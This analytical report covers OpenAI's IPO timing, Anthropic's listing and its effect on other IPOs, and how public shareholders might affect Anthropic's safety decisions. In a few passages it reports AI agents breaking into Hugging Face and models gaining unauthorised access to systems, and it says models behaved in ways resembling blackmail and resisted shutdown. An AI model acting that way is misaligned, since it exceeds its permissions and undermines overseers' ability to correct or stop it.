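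This argument is incomplete. The foundation controls OpenAI whether or not its shares trade, and its safety committee could halt a release at a listed company too. A listing should endanger safety decisions only if those powers are too weak, and in that case OpenAI already has a problem, because its private investors have put in more than $100 billion and want a return. Altman could fairly answer that daily trading adds a different kind of pressure. A listed company that stops training for two weeks may have to tell the market, and its employees see the value of their shares change the same day.

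OpenAI's corporate structure is unlikely to have caused the delay, because the foundation was already in control when OpenAI submitted its draft in June. If OpenAI asked shareholders for new voting rights before listing, as Anthropic did in September, that would be evidence that structure did play a part.

Lawsuits are also a weak explanation. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued in 2024 over its turn away from its nonprofit origins, and OpenAI still started the SEC process. California sued the company on 16 November over its July security incident, according to the Los Angeles Times, but Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing two months earlier. Companies can list during litigation if they describe the cases in the prospectus, as Anthropic did. A public filing soon after a major settlement would suggest that litigation had mattered more than it seems.

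### The July attack and the training pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The press had already reported the 2027 date, so the attack can't have caused the original delay, but it could have made OpenAI stick to that date.

Friar's remarks in August raised the prospect of an earlier listing, which suggests that the attack had not persuaded OpenAI's leaders that a listing was unsafe. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). The next day, Friar told staff that the IPO might come before 2027, depending on how business went. However, the leaders may not yet have agreed among themselves.

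Events in September fit Altman's explanation better. Jacob Coxon publicly warned about Anthropic and OpenAI three days before the interview. Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, and he told Fortune that it had discussed pauses at new levels of capability. Nine days later it began a pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them gained limited internet access. A pause like this during a road show would have forced OpenAI to consider whether it had to update its prospectus and tell investors.

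Anthropic also had break-ins and a training pause in the summer, but it still listed. OpenAI's incident was larger and drew more attention from the authorities, which may justify a different choice. Records of when OpenAI's board discussed the listing would show whether the incident changed anyone's mind. Without them, the evidence better supports safety as a reason for ruling out 2026 than as the reason for choosing 2027.

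### Letting Anthropic go first

Waiting also let OpenAI read Anthropic's margins, customer figures and computing contracts in the S-1 while keeping its own accounts private. It could see what description of extinction risk the SEC accepted and what price public investors would pay for a company that develops leading AI models. If learning from Anthropic's listing was its main motive, OpenAI would probably file after Anthropic has reported a quarter or two as a listed company, regardless of any developments in safety in the meantime.

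The early reports on SpaceX make the motive plausible, since OpenAI's leaders had already watched one large AI listing and become more cautious. But they probably didn't foresee how holding back would hurt OpenAI. The two companies compete for some of the same investors, and Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from them and from its own suppliers. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times. According to the newspaper, Anthropic's lower-than-expected IPO valuation also made it harder for OpenAI to defend its own.

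That last argument weakened two days after the article appeared, when Anthropic's shares closed 46% above the IPO price. If they hold that level, OpenAI's bankers will have a much better comparison to show investors.

### What OpenAI has said since Anthropic's debut

Two weeks before Anthropic's first trade, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California, that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027. *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) also reports his statement that most of OpenAI's revenue now comes from business customers, the market in which Anthropic had overtaken it.

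On 1 December the Financial Times narrowed the date to the first half of 2027. This fell within the period Friar had given in August, though some headlines called it a postponement. A listing after mid-February would require audited accounts for all of 2026, so investors would see the third-quarter loss in full.

OpenAI replied to the newspaper with growth figures, saying that its run-rate revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its estimate for 2026. Altman and Brockman had returned to the subject of safety the day before the reply, with their proposal for evolving limits on AI, but OpenAI has still not said what safety work it must finish before it sells shares.

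## Did Anthropic's listing set off a rush of other IPOs?

Anthropic's listing had not set off a rush of other IPOs by early December 2026. In August, bankers expected many companies to list before Anthropic, but by late October most of the large AI-related candidates had postponed or withdrawn their offerings. Anthropic contributed to the delays, because some companies did not want to compete with it for investors' money. Falling AI shares, rising interest rates and disagreements over price probably mattered at least as much, and the number of IPOs had been low all year.

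### Who tried to go first, and who waited

On 31 August, 杨's *Anthropic超级IPO在即，美国IPO市场掀起“抢跑潮”* relayed a Bloomberg report that companies were hurrying to list before Anthropic absorbed investors' attention. Aggreko, which rents out temporary power equipment, and CoVolt Power, a solar and energy storage company, had both filed publicly that month and looked likely to list before Anthropic. Inspire Brands, owned by the investment firm Roark Capital, might also list in the weeks before the midterm elections. Doug Adams of Citigroup expected six or more companies to raise over $1 billion each between Labor Day and the elections.

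October was much quieter. Institutional Investor's *It's Biopharma or Bust for the IPO Market* reported nine IPOs that month, seven of them in biopharma, so at most two of Aggreko, CoVolt and Inspire can have listed then. On 22 October, *Analysis-Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reported that Anthropic was the only technology company left on the autumn calendar. *Is Anthropic the IPO market's last hope for 2026?* (Chittum, 2026) described smaller deals that shrank or collapsed the same week.

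| Company | Plan | Position by 22 October | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oura, smart rings | Several billion dollars, as early as September | Pulled in September, hours before pricing | 杨, Chittum |
| SB Energy, digital infrastructure | More than $5 billion | Postponed | 杨, KSL |
| Nscale, AI computing | Public filing in September | Delayed until later in 2026 | KSL |
| Switch, data centres | Confidential filing in August, after a funding round at nearly $50 billion | Delayed until later in 2026 | 杨, KSL |
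| AirTrunk REIT and Firmus, AI infrastructure | – | Pulled or paused | KSL |
| Gravitics, space systems | $50 million | Cut its offering by 60% on 20 October | Chittum |
| Kepuni, manufacturing | $15 million | Withdrew on 19 October | Chittum |

None of these companies appears to have named Anthropic as its reason. The evidence for a link comes mainly from two unnamed people who told Reuters that other issuers were reluctant to compete with Anthropic for big investors' attention and capital. Reuters also gave reasons specific to each company. Nscale still had to answer comments from SEC staff, and Oura's offering had attracted few of the long-term funds that usually give a new stock a stable base of owners. Jay Ritter, the finance professor, told Chittum that some companies had pulled their IPOs because they would not accept a lower valuation.

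Reports differ on whether Elice, a South Korean AI company, went public. Chittum wrote that it had listed and that its shares fell 32% on the first day, the country's worst debut for a company raising more than $100 million. Reuters reported a day later that Elice had shelved its listing plans. Chittum's account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and cites Dealogic data, but neither outcome made AI listings look attractive.

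Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, gave more direct evidence in mid-November. He said that Anthropic's IPO was pushing other offerings into 2027, according to *Bank-of-America-Chef* (Dobler, 2026). A summary published with EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Widens Nasdaq's 2026 Lead Over NYSE in U.S. Listings* (2026) adds that he was referring to smaller companies, which wanted to give investors time to absorb the sale, and that he considered their deals still viable. His remark about timing deserves more weight than his confidence in the deals, because his bank sees clients' plans before the public does but earns fees only if the deals happen.

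Companies that did list had mixed results. Of the seven biopharma companies that debuted in October, Lycia Therapeutics was up 70% by 10 November and City Therapeutics about 2%, while the other five were trading at a loss.

### How a giant IPO can help or hurt smaller ones

A large, successful IPO gives investors a price to compare other companies with. Anthropic's IPO valued it at about 18.5 times its October run-rate revenue. At that multiple, a smaller AI developer with a run-rate of $2 billion would be worth $37 billion. At Anthropic's share price on 3 December, the multiple was about 27, which would make the smaller company worth $54 billion. Its owners would be much more willing to sell shares at the higher price, although investors might pay less for a company with slower growth or bigger losses.

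A successful IPO also gives investors profits to reinvest. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, told Chittum in October that a good debut by Anthropic would be "a huge win for the rest of the market" for this reason, and that the benefit could last into 2027. Investors who received IPO shares gained on the first day, and those who kept them were up 46% by 3 December. But Anthropic's late listing left other companies very little time to start a road show in 2026.

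Anthropic's suppliers get a further benefit. Nscale, for example, has a reported $45 billion contract with Anthropic, which now has another $117.6 billion to pay its bills. This should make Nscale's own shares easier to sell.

The opposite effect, usually called crowding out, occurs because investors have limited cash. Suppose a technology fund has $20 billion, including $100 million in cash, and buys $500 million of Anthropic shares. It must raise the other $400 million by selling about 2% of what it already owns. If chipmakers make up 30% of those holdings and the fund sells the same proportion of each holding, it sells $120 million of chip shares. If Nscale held its IPO in the same week, the fund would have to sell still more to take part. It might decline instead, or ask for a lower price.

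Individual investors could buy with savings rather than sell other shares. US money market funds held nearly $7.9 trillion in June, according to 董's *超级IPO、超级增发不断*. Index funds, however, keep almost no spare cash. If they spend $6 billion on Anthropic when it joins the Nasdaq-100, they must sell about $6 billion of the index's other stocks, or 0.75% of the $800 billion they hold.

Fund analysts also have limited time to read prospectuses and meet managers, so they may skip a small company in a week when a trillion-dollar one is going public. J.D. Moriarty of Bank of America said in August that the bank would advise smaller companies to be more careful, since the market was likely to be indifferent to them. Eddie Molloy of Morgan Stanley said that companies outside popular themes such as AI infrastructure and defence found it harder to attract buyers.

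The banks also had reason to prioritize Anthropic. They earned $550 million in fees from the sale, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Wall Street banks pocket $550 million in fees from Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which matches the difference between gross and net proceeds in the prospectus. A 7% fee on a $100 million IPO would earn them only $7 million. Anthropic also kept the bankers on its IPO off OpenAI work for six months, as Dina reported, citing Reuters. That probably had little effect on the wider market, because the restriction applied to small teams and large banks have other staff.

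A smaller company can avoid competing with a giant IPO by listing before or after it. Listing before is risky because funds may already be saving cash for the larger sale. Fourteen sizeable companies went public in the month before SpaceX, and by the end of August they had lost 9.5% on average, weighted by size. By then, US IPOs of 2026 as a whole had gained 5.6%, and the S&P 500 was up 13% for the year. The gap suggests that rushing to list before SpaceX was a mistake, but weaker companies may also have been the most anxious to do so.

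### Would the others have moved anyway?

SpaceX's June IPO may well have started the summer's enthusiasm. That month Jon Gray, president of the investment firm Blackstone, said that the IPO market had stabilized, and credited SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Blackstone had already listed three of its companies in 2026 and was preparing seven more. Companies on such schedules had begun preparing to list long before Anthropic published its S-1.

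High share prices also encouraged companies to sell stock. From January to mid-July 2026, they sold $344.7 billion of it, counting IPOs, further sales by listed companies and convertible bonds, according to Dealogic data in 金融界's *科技巨头掀起融资狂潮* (2026). That was more than in any full year from 2022 to 2025. Rob Arnott, chairman of the investment firm Research Affiliates, noted that companies tend to issue the most shares late in a rising market.

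Falling share prices help explain the retreat. The Nasdaq-100 lost 13% between early October and 18 November, and Reuters described a "punishing selloff" in AI computing companies such as CoreWeave. Rising interest rates also hurt companies that build data centres with borrowed money. A developer with $10 billion of floating-rate debt pays an extra $100 million a year for each percentage point that rates rise. These conditions would have given Switch or SB Energy good reason to wait even if Anthropic had stayed private. They do not explain why Oura withdrew, since it makes rings and pulled out before the market peaked.

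The hurry in August was partly due to the calendar. Companies usually avoid going public in late summer and return after Labor Day, and in 2026 a Federal Reserve meeting in mid-September and the elections on 3 November left them less time. Rob Stowe of Barclays predicted a busy September and October for these reasons. The first three IPOs of November were due in the week after the election, the same week Anthropic's road show began. All three companies were in health care, where many buyers are specialist funds with little interest in an AI developer.

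Changes in SEC rules are the weakest explanation. The SEC expanded confidential review in March 2025, too early to explain a burst of activity in August 2026 or a retreat two months later. The staff comments that delayed Nscale were part of an ordinary review.

Biopharma companies kept listing while AI infrastructure companies stopped. This could be because Anthropic was taking money from investors who buy AI stocks, but higher rates and the AI selloff would have had the same effect. The case for crowding out is therefore strongest for the small companies Moynihan described, which moved their dates by weeks, and weaker for the large data centre listings, which had several other reasons to wait.

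### The IPO market without its two giants

Measured in dollars, 2026 looks like an extraordinary year for IPOs. Dealogic counted 64 on Nasdaq and 42 on the New York Stock Exchange by about 19 November, which together raised $222.6 billion. Most of that went to SpaceX and Anthropic:

| Source and period | IPOs | Money raised | Money raised without SpaceX and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, to mid-June | about 160 | more than $120 billion | more than $45 billion |
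| SEC, first half | – | about $137 billion | $51 billion to $62 billion |
| Dealogic, to about 19 November | 106 | $222.6 billion | $55 billion to $66 billion |
| Renaissance Capital, to 10 November | 121 | – | – |

The ranges depend on whether a source counts SpaceX's over-allotment shares. The sources' totals also differ because they include different offerings, so subtracting one row from another would be misleading. In the Dealogic row, the average IPO raised $2.1 billion with the two giants and between $530 million and $640 million without them. If Dealogic's total also includes the Korean chipmaker SK Hynix, the other 103 companies raised only $29 billion to $40 billion.

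The IPO market looks much weaker when measured by the number of companies rather than the dollars raised. Renaissance counted 121 IPOs, 36% fewer than at the same point in 2025, which implies about 189 a year earlier. Anthropic can explain few of the roughly 68 missing IPOs. Renaissance's figures average 12.4 IPOs a month from January to September, so October's nine were only three or four below the usual pace for 2026. Even if Anthropic displaced all of those, the year would still have been a poor one for small issuers.

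### Other AI shares around 19 November

Crowding out could also lower the price of shares that already trade, if funds have to sell them to pay for Anthropic stock. Funds learned on the evening of 18 November how much Anthropic stock they would get, and the sale closed on the 20th, so any such selling should have been heaviest between those dates. The Nasdaq Composite did fall 2.3% on the 19th. The Nasdaq-100 had barely moved the day before, judging by the closing figures on 24/7 Wall St. on the morning of the debut.

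The timing of the index's moves fits that explanation less well. The index rose at first, even though funds that needed cash could already have been selling, and fell later amid new worries about the outlook for AI. Those worries would have hurt chipmakers and cloud companies whether or not Anthropic was selling shares. The $93.5 billion sale was also less than 0.2% of the value of the US stock market, though it was a larger share of what AI investors hold.

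An index cannot show what happened to individual chip shares, and their price changes alone would not show the cause. Suppose a chipmaker's stock normally moves one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq Composite. If the index fell 2.3% in a day, the stock would be expected to fall about 3.5%. If it fell 4%, a single analyst's report could explain the extra half a percentage point. Anthropic's effect on its suppliers is also ambiguous, because investors may sell Broadcom shares to buy Anthropic's, while Anthropic raises money to spend on Broadcom's chips.

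A slower effect may come from the total supply of stock. US companies have been buying back about $1 trillion of their own shares a year, Ritter told Reuters (*Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks*, 2026), and for much of the past decade this more than offset new issues. Net issuance was $612.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $205.1 billion in the first, according to Federal Reserve data. Reuters attributes most of the increase to SpaceX, which raised about $86 billion. SpaceX could account for that much only if the figures are annual rates, in which case the actual increase was about $102 billion. At an annual rate, Anthropic's $117.6 billion would add about $470 billion to the fourth-quarter figure.

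A larger supply of shares does not reliably push prices down. 董 cites a BCA Research study of about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years, which found that the S&P 500's median gain in the year after a large IPO was 8%, lower than at other times. The index fell in about a fifth of cases, which is not unusual for shares. In 2021, another year of very heavy issuance, it rose 27%.

Investors do not expect Anthropic's success to bring a rush of listings in 2027 either. *Wall Street's 2027 IPO outlook* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Nizar Tarhuni of PitchBook, speaking at a conference on 7 December, predicted an IPO market only slightly busier than in 2026. Tarhuni thought AI companies with no clear path to profit would find it hard to sell shares. Anthropic's listing does little to help them, because its operations nearly break even. Ashley MacNeill of Vista Equity Partners expected more deals but said the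 market would be "very open and shut", so companies would have to be ready when it opened. OpenAI, which has much heavier losses than Anthropic, may be a better test of whether investors will buy shares in unprofitable AI companies.

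## Will public shareholders make Anthropic less cautious?

Public shareholders cannot dismiss the founders who run Anthropic or order it to release a model. They can still influence its decisions through the share price, which affects employees' wealth and the cost of paying them in stock. The listing also gave Anthropic money and legal duties that could support caution. Nobody has measured which influence is stronger at a company like this, and most research on listed companies concerns innovation or profit, not safety.

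### How investors' pressure could reach safety decisions

| Route | How it could discourage caution | Effect of founder control |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' wealth | A delayed model lowers the value of staff shares | Leaves it untouched |
| Quarterly results | Managers avoid delays that would disappoint investors | Weakens it |
| Need for money | A low share price makes it dearer to raise money and pay staff | Leaves it mostly untouched |
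| Securities lawsuits | Managers write down less about problems | Leaves it untouched |
| Investors' campaigns | Funds demand faster releases or lower safety spending | Blocks them in votes, but not in public |

Employees' wealth is probably the most important of these. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock, according to WNYC's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), an NPR story. That averages about $44 million each, or roughly $17 million if the total includes the co-founders' shares. Before the listing, staff learned a new price only when Anthropic raised money or arranged a sale of their shares. Now they can see within minutes what a safety delay costs them. Staff will probably be most tempted to avoid bad news just before the lock-ups expire, when they can watch the price but cannot sell most of their shares.

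Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer with $17 million can afford to resign over a dangerous release, and one who has already sold some shares has less to lose from a fall in the share price. But the founders' votes don't protect the company from its staff's incentives, because employees run the safety tests and have their own vote on certain protections for the trust. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that even before the listing, Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

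Managers feel pressure from quarterly results mainly when shareholders can replace them. Anthropic's founders can miss a forecast and keep their jobs, and the October filing gave no growth guidance for 2027. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years asking investors for patience.

Pressure for profit might slow the development of more capable models. The research firm Forrester predicted in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that Anthropic would make its coding product cheaper to run before making it more capable. Slower development would ease one worry of safety researchers, but a company short of profit could also cut safety work.

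In one early test, investors did not punish Anthropic in the way critics had feared. On 30 November, the company announced that it had postponed training its next model. Its shares rose from a close below $83 on 25 November to $121.04 on 3 December. Other news may explain the rise, and a training delay of about six weeks costs less than holding back a finished product.

Anthropic had about $264 billion of liquidity after the IPO, so it doesn't need to sell more stock soon. Its fixed computing payments are a greater source of pressure. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic warned in its filing that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others, bring forward debt repayments and endanger its access to computers. Lenders and landlords can insist on payment regardless of who holds the votes. A low share price also raises the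 cost of paying staff in stock, because $1 billion of stock-based pay a quarter takes about 8.3 million new shares at $120 each, but 16.7 million at $60.

Shareholder lawsuits are harder to classify because they can encourage both caution and secrecy. When bad news causes a company's shares to drop sharply, American law firms often look for an earlier statement that the news contradicts, and sue on behalf of shareholders. A manager who fears such a suit might hold back a risky model, but might also prefer that nobody write a frank memo about its faults, since plaintiffs could later obtain it.

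Founder control matters most when investors campaign to change a company. Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, listed in 2015 without founder control and with a private certification as a socially responsible business. In 2017, after activist investors demanded better results, its board replaced the chief executive. The company cut more than a fifth of its staff and let the certification lapse.

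At Anthropic, the founders would defeat a campaign like that with their 50.1% of the vote. Losing among outside shareholders could still embarrass them, and the fund behind the campaign could sell its stock.

But the founders can just as easily defeat shareholders who want more caution. If pension funds proposed an independent safety audit before every release, the founders could use the same 50.1% of the vote to block it. Founder control therefore helps safety only if the founders' judgement is good.

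### How the listing could support caution

A listed company must keep publishing audited accounts and updating investors about its main risks. The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 ran to 69,800 words by Mills's count, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. In it, Anthropic told investors that four models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It also acknowledged that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down. A private company could have kept all this quiet, although Anthropic had already published the break-ins voluntarily.

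Financial auditors check a company's accounts but not its safety tests. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about AI's dangers to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The objection is fair, since risk factors cover only risks that could lose investors money.

Liability for misleading statements gives managers a stronger reason to be careful. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million in 2021, and Boeing paid the SEC $200 million the following year over misleading statements about the plane. An AI company could face similar claims if it assured investors that its safeguards worked while its own tests showed otherwise.

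The Boeing precedent also shows that this deterrent can be weak. Insurers paid the directors' settlement, and Boeing's managers already faced the same liability when they made the decisions in question. A company might respond to the threat by having its lawyers make its safety claims vaguer instead of making its product safer. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by WNYC, already warns that there can be "no assurance" its safeguards will prove adequate, which makes it harder for investors to argue that the company promised them safety.

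The third benefit is money from a wider group of investors. *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, by Straight Arrow News, points out that an IPO would make Anthropic less reliant on giant companies such as Google and Amazon. More than three quarters of the money Anthropic raised in November came from the public offering, and the rest came from its suppliers.

The new money makes Anthropic less dependent on others for finance, but not for computing power. It still has cloud computing contracts worth more than $230 billion with Google and Amazon. The money does give Anthropic more freedom to refuse a partner's terms, for example if a cloud company wanted access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to share.

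### What research on going public found

In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2011), the economist Shai Bernstein studied a closely related question, whether companies become less innovative after an IPO. He compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Simply comparing listed and private companies would be misleading, because companies tend to list when they are doing unusually well.

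Companies that withdrew their offerings might still have been weaker, so Bernstein used swings in the Nasdaq index while the banks were collecting orders. Suppose two similar software companies file in different months, and the index falls 15% just after the second files. The second is more likely to withdraw, for a reason that has little to do with the quality of its engineers. If many such pairs later differ in their inventions, going public is a likely cause.

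The study covered nearly 40,000 patents and thousands of technology companies that listed or withdrew plans to list between 1985 and 2003, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). In the 2011 version, going public cut the novelty of companies' innovations by 50% relative to companies that stayed private. The think tank Third Way gives a later estimate of a 40% fall in high-quality innovations over the five years after listing, or about six for every ten at a similar private company.

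Bernstein (2015) found that skilled inventors left companies after their IPOs and that those who stayed became less productive. The listed companies also attracted new staff and bought more innovation from outside, so going public changed how they innovated as well as how much they invented themselves.

The finding about departures is the most relevant to Anthropic, because its safety work depends on a small number of researchers who now have much less financial reason to stay. If the most cautious ones left and the company replaced them with people attracted by its success, its culture could change without any order from the founders or shareholders.

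The rest of the study applies less well to Anthropic. Bernstein measured patents, but AI companies keep many of their most valuable methods secret. Nearly all the companies in the study were tiny compared with Anthropic, and few had founders with a guaranteed majority. It is also unclear how a fall in novelty would affect safety, since it could slow the development of dangerous models or weaken the research that makes them safer.

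Research on founder control has similar limits. Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that American companies with two share classes were worth more when insiders owned more of the stock, and less when insiders had more of the votes. Anthropic's founders have half the votes and about 9% of the stock, the kind of gap linked to lower value in this research. But a founder who delays a profitable model for safety reasons could also lower the company's value, so the finding cannot show whether such founders are careful.

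### The record of other listed benefit corporations

Few public benefit corporations have listed. Delaware created the legal form in 2013, and Laureate Education, which runs private universities, held the first IPO of one in 2017. Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, was already listed when its shareholders voted almost unanimously to convert it in 2021, and it has remained very profitable. Allbirds, a shoe company known for its environmental promises, listed the same year and lost nearly all of its market value.

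These cases suggest that investors will accept the benefit corporation form and that it doesn't guarantee success or failure. They provide little evidence about safety, because none of these companies had to decide whether to release a product that might cause a catastrophe. No court appears to have forced a listed benefit corporation to put its public purpose ahead of profit.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might discount the stock because of this status. Anthropic still sold its shares above the planned price range, but there may have been a discount, since nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same business without its public purpose.

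Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation removes one legal obstacle to caution. Variant's *AI Governance* gives the example of Craigslist, whose founders wanted to keep its classified advertising site from becoming more commercial. They adopted a "poison pill", which made it expensive for eBay, a minority shareholder, to increase its stake. In 2010 a Delaware court struck it down because an ordinary company could not use such a defence to put its mission ahead of shareholders' returns. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh both the company's mission and shareholders' returns.

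An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that directors' duties to public shareholders discourage costly "red lines" such as Anthropic's limits on military use. This argument would be stronger if Anthropic were an ordinary company rather than a benefit corporation. Variant's warning is more relevant, because shareholders can drop benefit-corporation status by a simple majority. At Anthropic, public investors could not do this without the founders' support, and the directors would normally have to propose the change first.

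### A failed test late in the quarter

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model on 25 March. On 15 March, the model helps testers plan a serious cyberattack, a request it was supposed to refuse. Engineers think a fix will take two months, and the finance team expects the delay to cost $3 billion in sales.

If those sales had been spread evenly, only about $340 million would have come in during the last week of March, about 2% of revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. The other $2.7 billion or so would have come in the next quarter, so the delay would do little damage to the quarter that is ending. The pressure would come from investors' expectations for future quarters and from staff who know that the shares may fall when the news comes out.

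Anthropic's managers, under Dario Amodei, would probably decide first whether to release a model, since the prospectus doesn't seem to reserve that decision for the board. OpenAI's managers also decide first, though its nonprofit can halt a release. According to Stokel-Walker, a group of OpenAI's staff assesses the risk, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough.

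If the managers wanted to release the model anyway, the four directors chosen by the trust could insist on a board vote and outvote the other three. Anthropic's founders and employees could respond by trying to remove the trust's powers. According to WNYC, dissolving the trust requires approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Any one founder could therefore block it. The process would also take weeks at least, so a determined board could probably enforce a two-month delay before losing the power to do so.

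Anthropic would not have to disclose the failed test immediately. SEC rules require companies to report certain events, including a chief executive's departure and a material cybersecurity incident, within four business days, but a failed safety test is not one of them. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a misleading half-truth can.

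If Anthropic had said nothing about the release date, it could usually wait to disclose the delay. If executives had promised the model for March, they could not safely repeat the promise after 15 March. They also could not privately warn one large fund without telling everyone else, and staff who knew about the problem would have to stop trading the shares. The next financial report would have to mention the delay if it was likely to materially affect revenue. The METR evaluators working inside Anthropic might learn of the test much earlier, though the company can redact confidential details from what they publish.

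The possible lawsuits depend on the decision:

| Decision | Who could sue | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the model, and the shares fall | Shareholders who think the board neglected profit | Directors have wide freedom to balance safety against returns |
| Delay it, after repeating a date known to be wrong | Investors who bought because of the promise | They must prove that executives knew or were reckless |
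| Release it, and it causes serious harm | Victims, investors misled about safety, and shareholders acting for the company | Each must prove a separate legal wrong, and victims may struggle to show what caused the harm |
| Release it, and nothing goes wrong | Probably nobody with a strong case | The public has no general right to enforce the company's purpose |

People who bought shares in the IPO could not base a section 11 claim on the March test itself, because it came after the registration took effect. They might have a case if the same fault had existed in November and the prospectus had concealed it.

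An honest delay is therefore the safest choice legally. Once the failed test is in the company's records, releasing the model would give future plaintiffs strong evidence. The law is weakest in the case in the table's last row, where managers take a serious risk with other people's lives and nothing goes wrong. They then face almost no legal consequences, and the shares may rise.

### Does going public serve Anthropic's mission?

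Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, thinks the structure could fail in a dispute over a release like this one. He told NPR that founders and employees could "basically ally" against the trustees and neutralise their power. He added that if a safety decision hurt profits, the share price would react and investors would have reasons to press the company. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, a podcast recorded before the listing, Frazier (2026) and Tallarita discussed what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

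Tallarita's argument is persuasive because it doesn't depend on public shareholders winning a vote. The people who could weaken the trust are those with the most stock to lose. But the alliance he describes needs broad agreement. If NPR's account of the rules is right, a single dissenting founder could prevent the trust's dissolution. The founders' pledges also give them less financial reason to join.

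Two other Harvard researchers, Fried and Reiter (2026), worry instead that the trust might have too much power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* argues that guardians of a company's mission can harm both its investors and the mission itself. Its example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board for its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several American states sold their Unilever investments in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream in the occupied territory.

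In May 2026, when the pre-IPO rules still applied, Fried and Reiter thought this risk could explain why Anthropic had a "kill switch", which let a large enough majority of investors end the trust. Fortune (2026) reports that they considered Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's for this reason. Under the rules adopted with the listing, outside investors cannot remove the trust unless the founders agree, so the trust is safer from those investors but more dependent on the founders.

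Critics in the AI safety community mostly object to what Anthropic is building, whoever owns it. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on AI systems that build more powerful AI by themselves. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, was among them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account covers only people he knows, so it cannot show how common the view is. For those who hold it, the main problem with the IPO is that the money raised pays for research they want to stop.

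Others doubt the company's internal checks. In *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, Tangermann (2026) reports comments two experts made to The Verge. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had no "strong hopes" for the trust because it doesn't make daily decisions. The law professor Ann Lipton said the public must decide whether to trust the founders and trustees to balance society's interests. Tangermann goes further than Lipton and claims that a listed Anthropic will put shareholders first, but this fits poorly with the founders' voting majority.

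Anthropic weakened its responsible scaling policy while it was still private. Co-founder Jared Kaplan, quoted by Tech Policy Press, said of the change that unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Competition had therefore already made Anthropic less willing to bind itself. A listing adds to that pressure if investors judge the company mainly by whether it stays ahead.

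Anthropic argues that a safety-minded company has to succeed commercially before its rivals will copy it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that AI systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, adding that the money strengthened the company's resolve.

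The financial part of this case is sound. OpenAI was struggling to raise $20 billion privately that autumn, so Anthropic might not have raised $117.6 billion without a public offering. A company with that much cash can afford to postpone a model for months, but it can also afford to train the next one sooner. Anthropic has a reason to train sooner, because its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, as Mills reports it told investors in its prospectus. It also told them that the models' abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.
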